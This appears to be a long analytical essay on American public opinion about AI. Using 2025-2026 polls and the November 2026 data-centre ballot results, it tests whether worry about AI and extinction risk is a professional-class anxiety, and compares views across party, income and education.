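The people with the largest stake in AI are those who build it, and they are much more hopeful than the public. In a 2025 Pew Research Center study, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. Only 39 per cent of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64 per cent of the public. A later report by Stanford University's AI centre, described in Futurism's *Class Struggles*, also found academic researchers, industry insiders and analysts more optimistic than the public.

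A class explanation would predict this gap in optimism, since experts' salaries, shares and reputations depend on the technology. But experts also know more about it, and people who expect a technology to do harm are less likely to work on it. To separate these causes, a researcher could compare AI experts who own shares in AI companies with those who don't, or follow students from before they choose the field. If the optimism came mainly from money, the shareholders should be clearly more hopeful.

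A researcher can expect AI to improve medicine and schools over the next twenty years and still think there is some chance that it ends in disaster. Depending on how the question was worded, between about 38 and 51 per cent of the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed put the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster at 10 per cent or more. Salaries and shares might explain researchers' optimism, but they make the belief that AI could end in disaster harder to explain.

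## Public concern by party

Party affiliation is another way to test the professional-anxiety argument. American college graduates now lean Democratic and voters without degrees lean Republican, so a worry specific to professionals should be weak among Republicans.

The parties overlap a good deal in occupation. In March 2026, 47 per cent of employed Democrats and 35 per cent of employed Republicans told Quinnipiac University that they had a white-collar job, while 28 per cent of employed Democrats and 41 per cent of employed Republicans had a blue-collar one. Even a strong effect of class on opinion would therefore produce only a modest gap between the parties.

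### Republicans worry too, but less intensely

The table shows how the parties answered the main questions in that poll.

| Answer (per cent) | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 78 | 80 | 89 | 11 |
| Very concerned | 28 | 42 | 49 | 21 |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 52 | 58 | 59 | 7 |
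| AI will reduce job opportunities | 61 | 73 | 78 | 17 |
| Government isn't doing enough to regulate AI | 59 | 80 | 88 | 29 |
| Oppose the military using AI to select targets | 27 | 56 | 72 | 45 |

If each party makes up about three-tenths of the sample, chance alone could produce a gap of 8 or 9 points. The gap on daily life is within that range, the gap on overall concern is just outside it, and the others are too large to be due to chance.

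Nearly four in five Republicans are concerned about AI, which is hard to square with a worry peculiar to professionals. A defender of the argument could point to the share who are *very* concerned, which is 21 points higher among Democrats. But education can't account for that gap, because 39 per cent of graduates and 38 per cent of non-graduates were very concerned in the same poll. Suppose the share of graduates were 30 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, which surely exaggerates the real difference. That would make Democrats more likely to be very concerned by only

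0.30 × (39 − 38) = 0.3 points.

Overall concern is 9 points higher among graduates. By the same calculation, this accounts for 2.7 points of the 11-point gap between the parties, so most of the gap must come from something else.

Trust in the people in power is a likely explanation for the gaps between the parties. The gaps are widest on regulation and the military, and Republicans held the White House when Quinnipiac ran its poll. Answers about whether the government regulates AI enough therefore partly reflect views of President Trump. Democrats and Republicans nearly agree on questions about daily life, which no party controls.

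Other pollsters also found small gaps between the parties when they asked broad questions. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2026), 84 per cent of Republicans, 85 per cent of Democrats and 87 per cent of independents thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. According to YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026), 66 per cent of Republicans, 59 per cent of independents and 71 per cent of Democrats said around the start of June that AI was advancing too quickly. The parties differ more on strong concern. In September, 29 per cent of Republicans and 53 per cent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). That 24-point gap is close to the one Quinnipiac found on strong concern six months earlier.

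Republicans are also more hopeful about AI's effect on their own lives. In YouGov's June poll, 46 per cent of them expected it to be positive and 28 per cent negative, while Democrats and independents were more likely to expect a negative effect than a positive one. Better-off Americans are more hopeful in most polls, so if class alone explained these views, Republicans, as the party with fewer graduates, should have been more pessimistic.

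The best evidence for the class argument is about people's own jobs, and it is mixed. Quinnipiac found almost no party difference among workers, with 26 per cent of Republicans and 24 per cent of Democrats concerned that AI might make their job obsolete. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 21 per cent of Republicans and 35 per cent of Democrats worried that AI could cost them their job or some of their hours. Among those who work, the figures are about 31 and 48 per cent. Quinnipiac's groups were so small that it could have missed a real Democratic lead of about 10 points, so Democrats probably worry more about their own work. Annenberg didn't publish the answers by occupation within each party, so it is unknown whether the additional worried Democrats are professionals.

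### The gap since Trump took office

Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) shows that a larger share of Republicans than Democrats had been more concerned than excited about AI since 2021. In 2023 the shares were 59 per cent for Republicans and 46 per cent for Democrats. By June 2025 concern had fallen to 50 per cent among Republicans and risen to 51 per cent among Democrats. The education divide between the parties was already wide in 2023, so if worry about AI were mainly a professional-class view, Democrats should have been the more concerned party then.

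Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made AI infrastructure a priority. Pew's figures for 2023 and 2025 can't show whether Republicans became less concerned before or after that, but the answers to its questions about trust closely fit the change of government. In 2024, under President Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats gave that answer in February 2026. Distrust of American companies to develop AI responsibly was about equal in the two parties in 2024 (60 and 59 per cent), but by 2026 it was 12 points higher among Democrats. People's class positions changed very little in those two years, so the change of party in the White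 House seems a better explanation for these shifts.

Annenberg's two surveys are the best check on whether the gap is still growing, because more than nine in ten respondents took part in both. Annenberg surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and counted independents who lean toward a party as members of that party.

| Answer (per cent) | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Change in gap |
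|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 53 | 58 | 77 | 80 | 24 to 22 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 39 | 54 | 57 | 69 | 18 to 15 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 38 | 36 | 45 | 41 | 7 to 5 |

All three gaps narrowed slightly, by amounts small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to data centres changed more, rising 15 points among Republicans and 12 among Democrats in four months, even though a Republican administration was promoting the centres.

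Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Republicans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 41 per cent in 2025 to 35 per cent in 2026. Republicans were still the most trusting group, but their trust fell the most, so the gap between them and the other groups must also have narrowed. Together with Pew's figures, this suggests that the parties moved apart around the change of government and mostly stopped doing so in 2026.

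An autumn poll found a wider gap between the parties. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. It found that 54 per cent of Republicans and 76 per cent of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, a gap of 22 points, compared with 5 in YouGov's June poll. Altman, Amodei and Musk had called for a slowdown in September, and Trump rejects such warnings, so Republicans may have been following their president. But the two pollsters recruit respondents and word the question differently. Even YouGov's own figure for all adults fell from 71 per cent in May to 65 per cent three weeks later, when it used a similar but not identical wording. Only a repeat by the same pollster could show whether the gap really grew that much.

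Large majorities of both parties still told AP-NORC that the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control and protecting workers. They disagreed more about the environment and competition with other countries. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans and 39 per cent said neither could be trusted. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that voters slightly favoured the Republicans in another September poll, by the New York Times and Siena, while Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), also from September, found that independents sided with the Democrats. So far AI isn't identified with either party in the way that abortion and gun control are.

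### Opponents in both parties

Congress has divided over AI in unusual ways. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed freeze on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Two months later Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal testing, including for loss of human control. Hawley has also worried about data centres and their possible effect on electricity rates (Fortune, 2025). In December 2025 Bernie Sanders, on the left, called for a national halt to data centre construction. Bannon and Beck had already signed the call to ban superintelligence alongside prominent Democrats.

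Hawley's testing bill is close to what the AI safety movement wants, whereas Sanders talks mostly about billionaires, jobs and power bills. Both present AI as something rich companies are doing to ordinary people, and neither is an obvious spokesman for anxious professionals.

Most of the prominent candidates who campaigned against data centres in the November 2026 elections were Democrats. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) lists several winners. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, had asked for a halt to new projects until the legislature could restrict them. Keisha Lance Bottoms in Georgia and Hannah Pingree in Maine had also called for pauses. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wanted to end a tax break for data centres that the research group Good Jobs First expects to cost the state about $3.3 billion.

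Rodriguez also made a class argument, but it differed from Blix and Glimmer's. He thought poor rural counties were paying for a boom that enriched others, and that their residents knew it.

In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican senator Jon Husted after advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". The Republicans' Senate campaign committee had reportedly described data centres in a memo as an anchor around Husted's neck. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that wants to keep very large data centres out, backed charter changes in ten cities and villages, and voters passed all ten.

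### The data centre votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. CNBC counted 41 measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026) counts 47, partly because the tracker it uses includes a category from Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) for rules that residents wrote to stop a data centre but that never mention one. On either count, supporters of restrictions lost only once.

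That side took 73 per cent of the roughly 260,000 votes across Lundry's 47 measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The question didn't mention data centres, so the result is weak evidence of enthusiasm for them.

The results were similar in Republican and Democratic areas and in different states. In Wilmington, Ohio, which is in a county that voted heavily for Trump in 2024, about 80 per cent of voters chose to overturn the council's rezoning of some 546 acres. In Alhambra, a city in heavily Democratic Los Angeles County, 83 per cent voted to lock in a ban. In the CBS News exit poll that Lundry cites, 62 per cent of Republicans, 78 per cent of independents and 87 per cent of Democrats opposed a data centre in their community.

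The victories against data centres don't fit a movement of professionals either. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) traces much of the opposition to Black-led groups in Memphis that challenged pollution from Musk's xAI site. Citizens' petitions, not elected officials, put more than half of the measures on the ballot. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said people on the doorstep almost always raised utility bills and data centres.

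### Electricity bills and AI risk

Someone who votes against a data centre to keep the power bill down may have no opinion about AI. Lundry thinks this was an affordability election, in which data centres were the one part of the pressure on household budgets that voters could see and vote against. The main evidence is a survey of 1,952 registered voters by the firm TrueDot.ai. Higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centres at 23 per cent, followed by harms from AI and strain on the grid at 15 per cent each, and water use at 13 per cent. OpenAI paid for the survey and would rather voters objected to data centres' electricity use than to AI itself, so a second source would help.

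Quinnipiac asked opponents of local data centres whether electricity costs, water use or noise were among their reasons, and 72, 64 and 41 per cent respectively said yes. It didn't include AI itself among the reasons, so the results don't show how many people opposed the data centres because of concern about AI.

When Stockton University polled New Jersey voters, 40 per cent opposed data centres nationally, 52 per cent in New Jersey and 65 per cent in their own town. A dangerous AI model would be just as dangerous wherever it was trained, so people who oppose data centres because they fear AI should oppose them everywhere. At least 25 of the 65 points of local opposition must therefore come from people with local objections. The other 40 could include people who fear AI, but also people who worry about the national grid or the climate.

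The restrictions would have won these votes without fear of AI. If 15 per cent of local voters were mainly worried about AI's harms, and all of them had switched sides, the restrictions would still have won 58 per cent of the total vote. Those harms include lost jobs and fake videos, so the share worried about catastrophe was presumably smaller.

Claims that data centres decided the congressional elections have the same problem. In the NBC News exit poll, 56 per cent called "AI and data centers" a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but that item combines two issues. Question wording also affects the results. TrueDot asked half its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 per cent said a lot or some. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 per cent said yes. When voters were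 asked to name their most important issue, 3 per cent picked data centres.

Local disputes can still restrain AI developers, whatever the voters' motives. A company that can't build a data center in Wilmington has less computing power or pays more for it. People who fear superintelligence may welcome that, though they did little to create the concern about electricity that led to it.

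## Whether public worry is the same as the AI safety view

Most of the polls that split Americans by income, education or party asked about AI in general, so defenders of class explanations can reply that these polls don't test their claim. Class explanations are about who believes AI poses a catastrophic risk, and a warehouse worker's dislike of AI is poor evidence of that.

The reply has some force, because unease is much more common than fear. Around the start of April 2026, 46 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that AI's effects on society would be negative, but only 23 per cent chose "scared" from a list of feelings about it. Holding the catastrophic-risk view also takes more than fear, because it means thinking that preventing a disaster should be a priority. Pollsters have asked whether people are afraid and whether they think prevention should be a priority, but rarely in the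 same survey.

### How many Americans worry about extinction

In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth, and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. The survey had just mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which may have primed people to worry, so YouGov put the question to a new sample of 1,000. This time the phrase came later in the survey, and people could first say that AI could not possibly end humanity. One in ten said so, but the share who were concerned was again 46 per cent.

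YouGov has repeated the question several times since then.

| Date | People polled | Very or somewhat concerned (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 (second poll) | 1,000 | 46 |
| November to December 2024 | 1,110 | 36 |
| March 2025 | 1,132 | 37 |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43 |
| February to March 2026, about "a technology", not AI by name | 2,177 | 41 |

The late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs, a marketing publication. YouGov (2025) reported the increase between March and June 2025, which is barely larger than chance would produce. Over the whole period, the share has risen and fallen with no clear trend.

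Fear of extinction from AI is too common to be confined to professionals. NBC's pollsters counted 23 per cent of voters as professionals or managers. Even if all of them shared that fear, they would make up only about half of the 43 per cent who were concerned in June 2025. The rest would have to be clerks, manual workers, people without jobs and pensioners, although some of the pensioners would be retired professionals.

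Most of this concern is mild, however. In the March 2025 tables from YouGov (2025), 14 per cent of respondents were very concerned about extinction. Far more were very concerned about each of the fifteen other possible harms they rated, from 33 per cent for worse mental health to 58 per cent for fake videos and recordings.

### Extinction by income and party

Asking people how concerned they are about one danger doesn't make them compare it with others. In August 2025 YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Robots or AI came fifth, with 16 per cent, behind causes including nuclear war (55 per cent), a pandemic (26 per cent) and an asteroid (22 per cent). Many people who are concerned about extinction from AI evidently think something else is more likely to kill everyone.

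The tables for this question include income and party, so they offer a rare chance to check whether fear of extinction itself varies by class.

| Chose as a likely cause (per cent) | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $100,000 | Over $100,000 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots or AI | 15 | 16 | 21 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| Nuclear war | 48 | 59 | 58 | 56 | 53 | 55 |
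| Climate change | 29 | 38 | 37 | 56 | 33 | 12 |
| Don't know | 14 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Richer families chose AI slightly more often, as the professional-anxiety argument predicts. But the gap between the highest and lowest income bands is 6 points, and chance alone could produce a gap of about 8 in groups of this size. Poorer people were also more likely to have no answer. Among people who had one, about 17 per cent of the lowest band and 22 per cent of the highest chose AI.

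The party figures are evidence against the professional-anxiety argument, because Democrats, the party with more graduates, were the least likely to choose AI. That gap may also be due to chance. The limit of three answers could have widened it, since more than half of Democrats chose climate change, compared with 12 per cent of Republicans. When YouGov asked in early 2026 about extinction caused by "a technology", without a limit on answers, Democrats were the more concerned party, at 46 per cent compared with 37 per cent of Republicans.

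In the same survey, 43 per cent of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned, almost the same as the 41 per cent of all Americans. Technology workers are the group whose pay and skills are closest to the subject.

### Belief without priority

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one.

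About 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction from AI and ranked AI among their top two issues, which is about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction. Among other voters, 5 to 6 per cent (about 4 in 73) ranked AI in their top two. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but people who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than other voters to rank it as a top issue.

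Members of the AI safety movement change careers over the danger, while most voters who expect extinction rank it below other issues. This is the best evidence defenders of class explanations have that the views they are explaining differ from public opinion. Ranking is a strict test, though, because a voter worried about rent and her mother's hospital bills could put AI third and still want the government to act on it. Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change fast. He compares it with abortion, where polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but hardly showed how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022 until it happened.

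Trippenbach and colleagues drew on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, in which the public also ranked AI low, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They then tested which messages would move Americans to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. The researchers belong to organisations that want the public to mobilise on AI risk, so this result did not help their cause.

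### How wording moves the answers

The share of people who say they fear an AI catastrophe can nearly double depending on the answers a poll offers. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI dominating humans. Respondents could say they were somewhat, very, extremely or not at all concerned, so anyone with a slight worry was counted as concerned. YouGov offers two concerned answers and two unconcerned ones. In March 2025, 37 per cent of its respondents were concerned about extinction and 27 per cent were "not very concerned". If the second group is counted as slightly worried, YouGov's figure rises to 64 per cent, close to Verasight's.

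People also accept statements that seem to conflict. Android Central (2025) describes a Yahoo and YouGov poll from October 2025 in which most Americans thought AI would destroy humanity one day, and 61 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence. At least one person in ten must therefore have accepted both ideas. A person can hold both consistently, for instance by expecting terrorists to make a plague with an AI less intelligent than humans, but it is more likely that many people hadn't thought about the two together.

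Support for policy is just as sensitive. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) covers an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. Each respondent compared three policies in pairs: no regulation, mandatory safety measures for the most advanced models ("guardrails"), and a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than existing ones.

| Answer (per cent) | All | Graduates | No degree |
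|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a ban to no regulation | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| Prefer guardrails to no regulation | 78 | 83 | 74 |
| Prefer a ban to guardrails | 21 | 13 | 25 |
| Agree that losing control of AI is a serious risk Congress should address | 84 | 86 | 82 |
| Agree that the most powerful systems need an "off switch" | 86 | 87 | 85 |

When the alternative was doing nothing, 63 per cent of voters wanted to ban more powerful AI, but only 21 per cent did when guardrails were also an option. A campaigner and an opponent could therefore truthfully report different levels of support. At least 42 of the 63 points came from people who didn't prefer a ban once they could choose guardrails, and who had mostly chosen it because they opposed doing nothing. Choosing guardrails doesn't mean dismissing the danger, because the description of guardrails included preventing AI from evading human control.

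Showing people arguments seems to change their answers less than offering them alternatives. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a pause was 57 per cent among people shown no arguments, 61 per cent among those shown the warning from the open letter that had called for one, and 60 per cent among those shown both the warning and its critics' reply.

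*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI policy, has as its headline finding that 86 per cent of voters want an off switch. That result comes from an agree-or-disagree question, a type that tends to inflate agreement because agreeing is easy and respondents don't have to give anything up. The item on losing control is weaker still because it combines a claim that the risk is serious with a call for Congress to address it. A respondent who doubts the risk but likes the idea of Congress paying attention has no good answer.

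Biased wording would distort the overall results more than the comparison between classes, unless it affected graduates and non-graduates differently. The two groups barely differ on the agree-or-disagree items. When choosing between a ban and guardrails, people without degrees chose the ban almost twice as often as graduates, a 12-point gap that is too large to be chance. If fear of superintelligence were a professional anxiety, graduates should have been more likely to choose the ban. People may also vote to ban more powerful AI because they dislike AI, so the result is better evidence that they want to stop it than that they expect extinction.

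Graduates were more likely than people without degrees to support safeguards that professionals would run. Eighty per cent of graduates supported a bill requiring safety tests before release, compared with 66 per cent of people without degrees. Support for giving the federal office that tests AI models a permanent basis in law was 73 per cent among graduates and 58 per cent among people without degrees. People without degrees were more often unsure, but also more often opposed. Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar preference for government authority among elites. Class may therefore influence which remedy people prefer even where it has little influence on how much they worry.

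### Whether classes fear different things

Workers and professionals could be equally concerned about AI but fear different things, with workers afraid of layoffs and professionals afraid of superintelligence. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research on reasoning and decisions, asked 403 Americans to rate sixteen concerns about AI from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned) (Travis M., *What concerns people about AI?*).

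Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people most. Job losses came fourth and the concentration of power fifth. The researchers defined superintelligence as AI that far surpasses humans and might use its power in harmful ways. It came thirteenth, between people secretly passing off AI work as their own and floods of low-quality AI content, but its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned".

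A regression then estimated how people's average concern varied with age, gender, education, class, household income, politics, religion and several other traits. Class, income and education made no detectable difference. Women were slightly more concerned than men, and people who described themselves as spiritual were slightly more concerned than people who didn't. Together, the traits accounted for only 8 per cent of the variation in concern.

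The researchers also checked each of the sixteen concerns separately and reported every statistically significant correlation stronger than 0.15. None involved class, income or education. Conservatives worried less about inequality and discrimination, and spiritual people worried more about superintelligence, autonomous weapons and relationships with AI. A weak class effect could still exist, because with 403 people a correlation can easily be off by 0.1. But a correlation of 0.15 would account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in a concern, which isn't much for a theory meant to explain people's worries.

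The participants came from an online recruitment platform, and three-quarters reported at least moderate knowledge of AI, so they may not represent Americans in general. If people with little knowledge of AI differ more by class, this study would not have shown it.

When asked about AI's effects before they saw the list, 43 per cent of participants were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and 2.4 per cent were more concerned about their own lives. If participants feared mainly for their own position, more of them would presumably have said they were more concerned about themselves.

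### Whether the fear spread from the top

Even if fear of extinction from AI is about equally common in every class, a critic could still trace it to class. The critic could argue that executives, researchers and journalists had the idea first and spread it through the media until people in every class reported it to pollsters. This argument follows Marx and Engels's claim that the class that controls material production also controls mental production.

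In this form, the argument fits any poll result. If one class worries more than the others, proponents can call it the source of the idea, and if the classes don't differ, they can say the idea has spread. To be testable, the argument has to predict who will become afraid and when. Concern should rise with news coverage of AI risk and be low among people who follow little news.

The timing gives mixed support to the idea that elites persuaded the public to worry. YouGov's highest figure, 46 per cent, came in April 2023, just after the open letter calling for a pause had been in the news. By the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36 per cent, despite the one-sentence statement on extinction, an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and much more coverage in between. If elites were steadily persuading the public, concern should have grown. A brief rise after a news story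 followed by a fall is compatible with media influence, but that would explain the temporary 10 points better than the 36 per cent who were still concerned.

The best check would be a survey from before the coverage began, but long-run comparable data on opinion about AI is rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* Even a survey from 2015 wouldn't fully settle the question, because people had already seen *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*.

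Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the open letter, the statement and the summit. Searches for AI regulation were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that families connected with chatbots. So the warnings from prominent people led few others to look the subject up. People can absorb an idea without searching for it, though, and in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments five headlines raised concern about extinction a little.

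Respondents in these surveys were not asked how much news they follow, so self-reported knowledge of AI and use of AI tools have to stand in for exposure. In late 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. In April 2023 the figures were 63 per cent among people who used AI tools somewhat or very often and 37 per cent among people who never did. Both comparisons favour the idea that the fear spreads from those closest to the subject, although more than a third of people who never used AI tools were also concerned.

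Age complicates both comparisons. In April 2023, 60 per cent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Young people use AI more, which could explain much of the gap between users and non-users. Older people tend to follow the news more closely, so they should be more concerned than young people if fear of extinction came mainly from newspapers and television. The fear might come from social media instead, in which case a critic should look at who posts there and who owns the platforms.

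Clearer Thinking's results also count against the idea that learning about AI makes people more afraid of it. Self-rated knowledge of AI didn't predict concern. In an experiment, half the participants read only a short definition of each danger, while the other half also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence ended with the possible death of all life on earth. Across the sixteen concerns, the group that read more had an average score 0.14 points higher on the 0 to 4 scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

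Voters also don't simply repeat what experts think. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared 400 registered American voters with 120 researchers who had published at the leading machine learning conferences. Both groups thought existential risks less likely than other kinds, but voters thought them more likely than the researchers did, and voters also wanted slower development. This is only modest evidence against the argument, because the elite views that reach voters may come from the few alarmed researchers whom journalists interview.

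Learning about a danger from the media is different from believing in it because of somebody else's class interest. Most people who think smoking causes cancer have never read a medical study. They heard the claim from people they trusted and found it convincing. To tell people who were convinced from people who were only repeating a headline, a researcher would have to give both groups the best argument that AI won't cause extinction. Those repeating a headline should change their minds more easily.

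### Whether one answer hides several fears

A voter who tells a pollster that AI will probably end humanity may be thinking of a war, a financial crash or the Book of Revelation. Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument, that each class has its own reason to fear a machine takeover. If they are right, two people can give the same poll answer for almost entirely different reasons.

There is decent evidence that people's answers about extinction are not very specific to the cause. In early 2026 about as many Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end humanity as had been concerned about AI the summer before. In April 2023 one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction that YouGov listed, including an alien invasion and a worldwide inability to have children. They made up roughly 10 points of the 46 per cent who were concerned about AI. Naming a cause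 also raised concern. Only 43 per cent were concerned about human extinction in general, compared with the 46 per cent concerned about extinction by AI, although anyone who fears extinction by AI must logically fear extinction.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that voters who thought catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation were likely tended to think a financial meltdown was likely too, and that voters linked catastrophe with conflict between states. The researchers surveyed mostly judged the likelihood of each danger separately. A voter's fear of catastrophe may therefore be part of a wider fear that society is breaking down.

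In surveys by Trippenbach and colleagues, people with lower incomes were more worried about AI's negative effects. The researchers think these people see AI as part of a system that already works against them. This is also a class explanation, but it is about poorer people, and it would predict that someone who distrusts banks and governments also distrusts AI.

In Clearer Thinking's data, a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation across all sixteen concerns, so someone who worried a lot about one tended to worry about the rest. This fits with general unease, but it could also arise because some people give high ratings on any survey. Either way, much of the other half of the variation could come from people's fears about particular things.

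None of this yet supports Blix and Glimmer's version, which needs the hidden fears to differ by class. Clearer Thinking found no sizeable difference in what people of different classes feared, but its survey offered ready-made dangers, so it can't show what people had in mind when they chose one. Open questions can show this. Pew Research Center (2025) asked 5,023 adults in June 2025 to describe AI's risks in their own words. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports spoken answers from 1,087 adults, recorded in March and April.

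A pollster could use the same method on people who think AI is likely to cause extinction, asking them how it would happen before offering any list, and compare the answers by occupation. If Blix and Glimmer are right, warehouse workers would talk about bosses and surveillance, while lawyers and programmers would talk about becoming useless. If people of every class described systems that escape control or help someone build a weapon, they would simply agree with the safety researchers. If they mostly described debt, war or divine judgement, the 27 per cent in The Argument's poll would largely measure pessimism. A question on how often respondents follow the news would test the media argument in the same survey.
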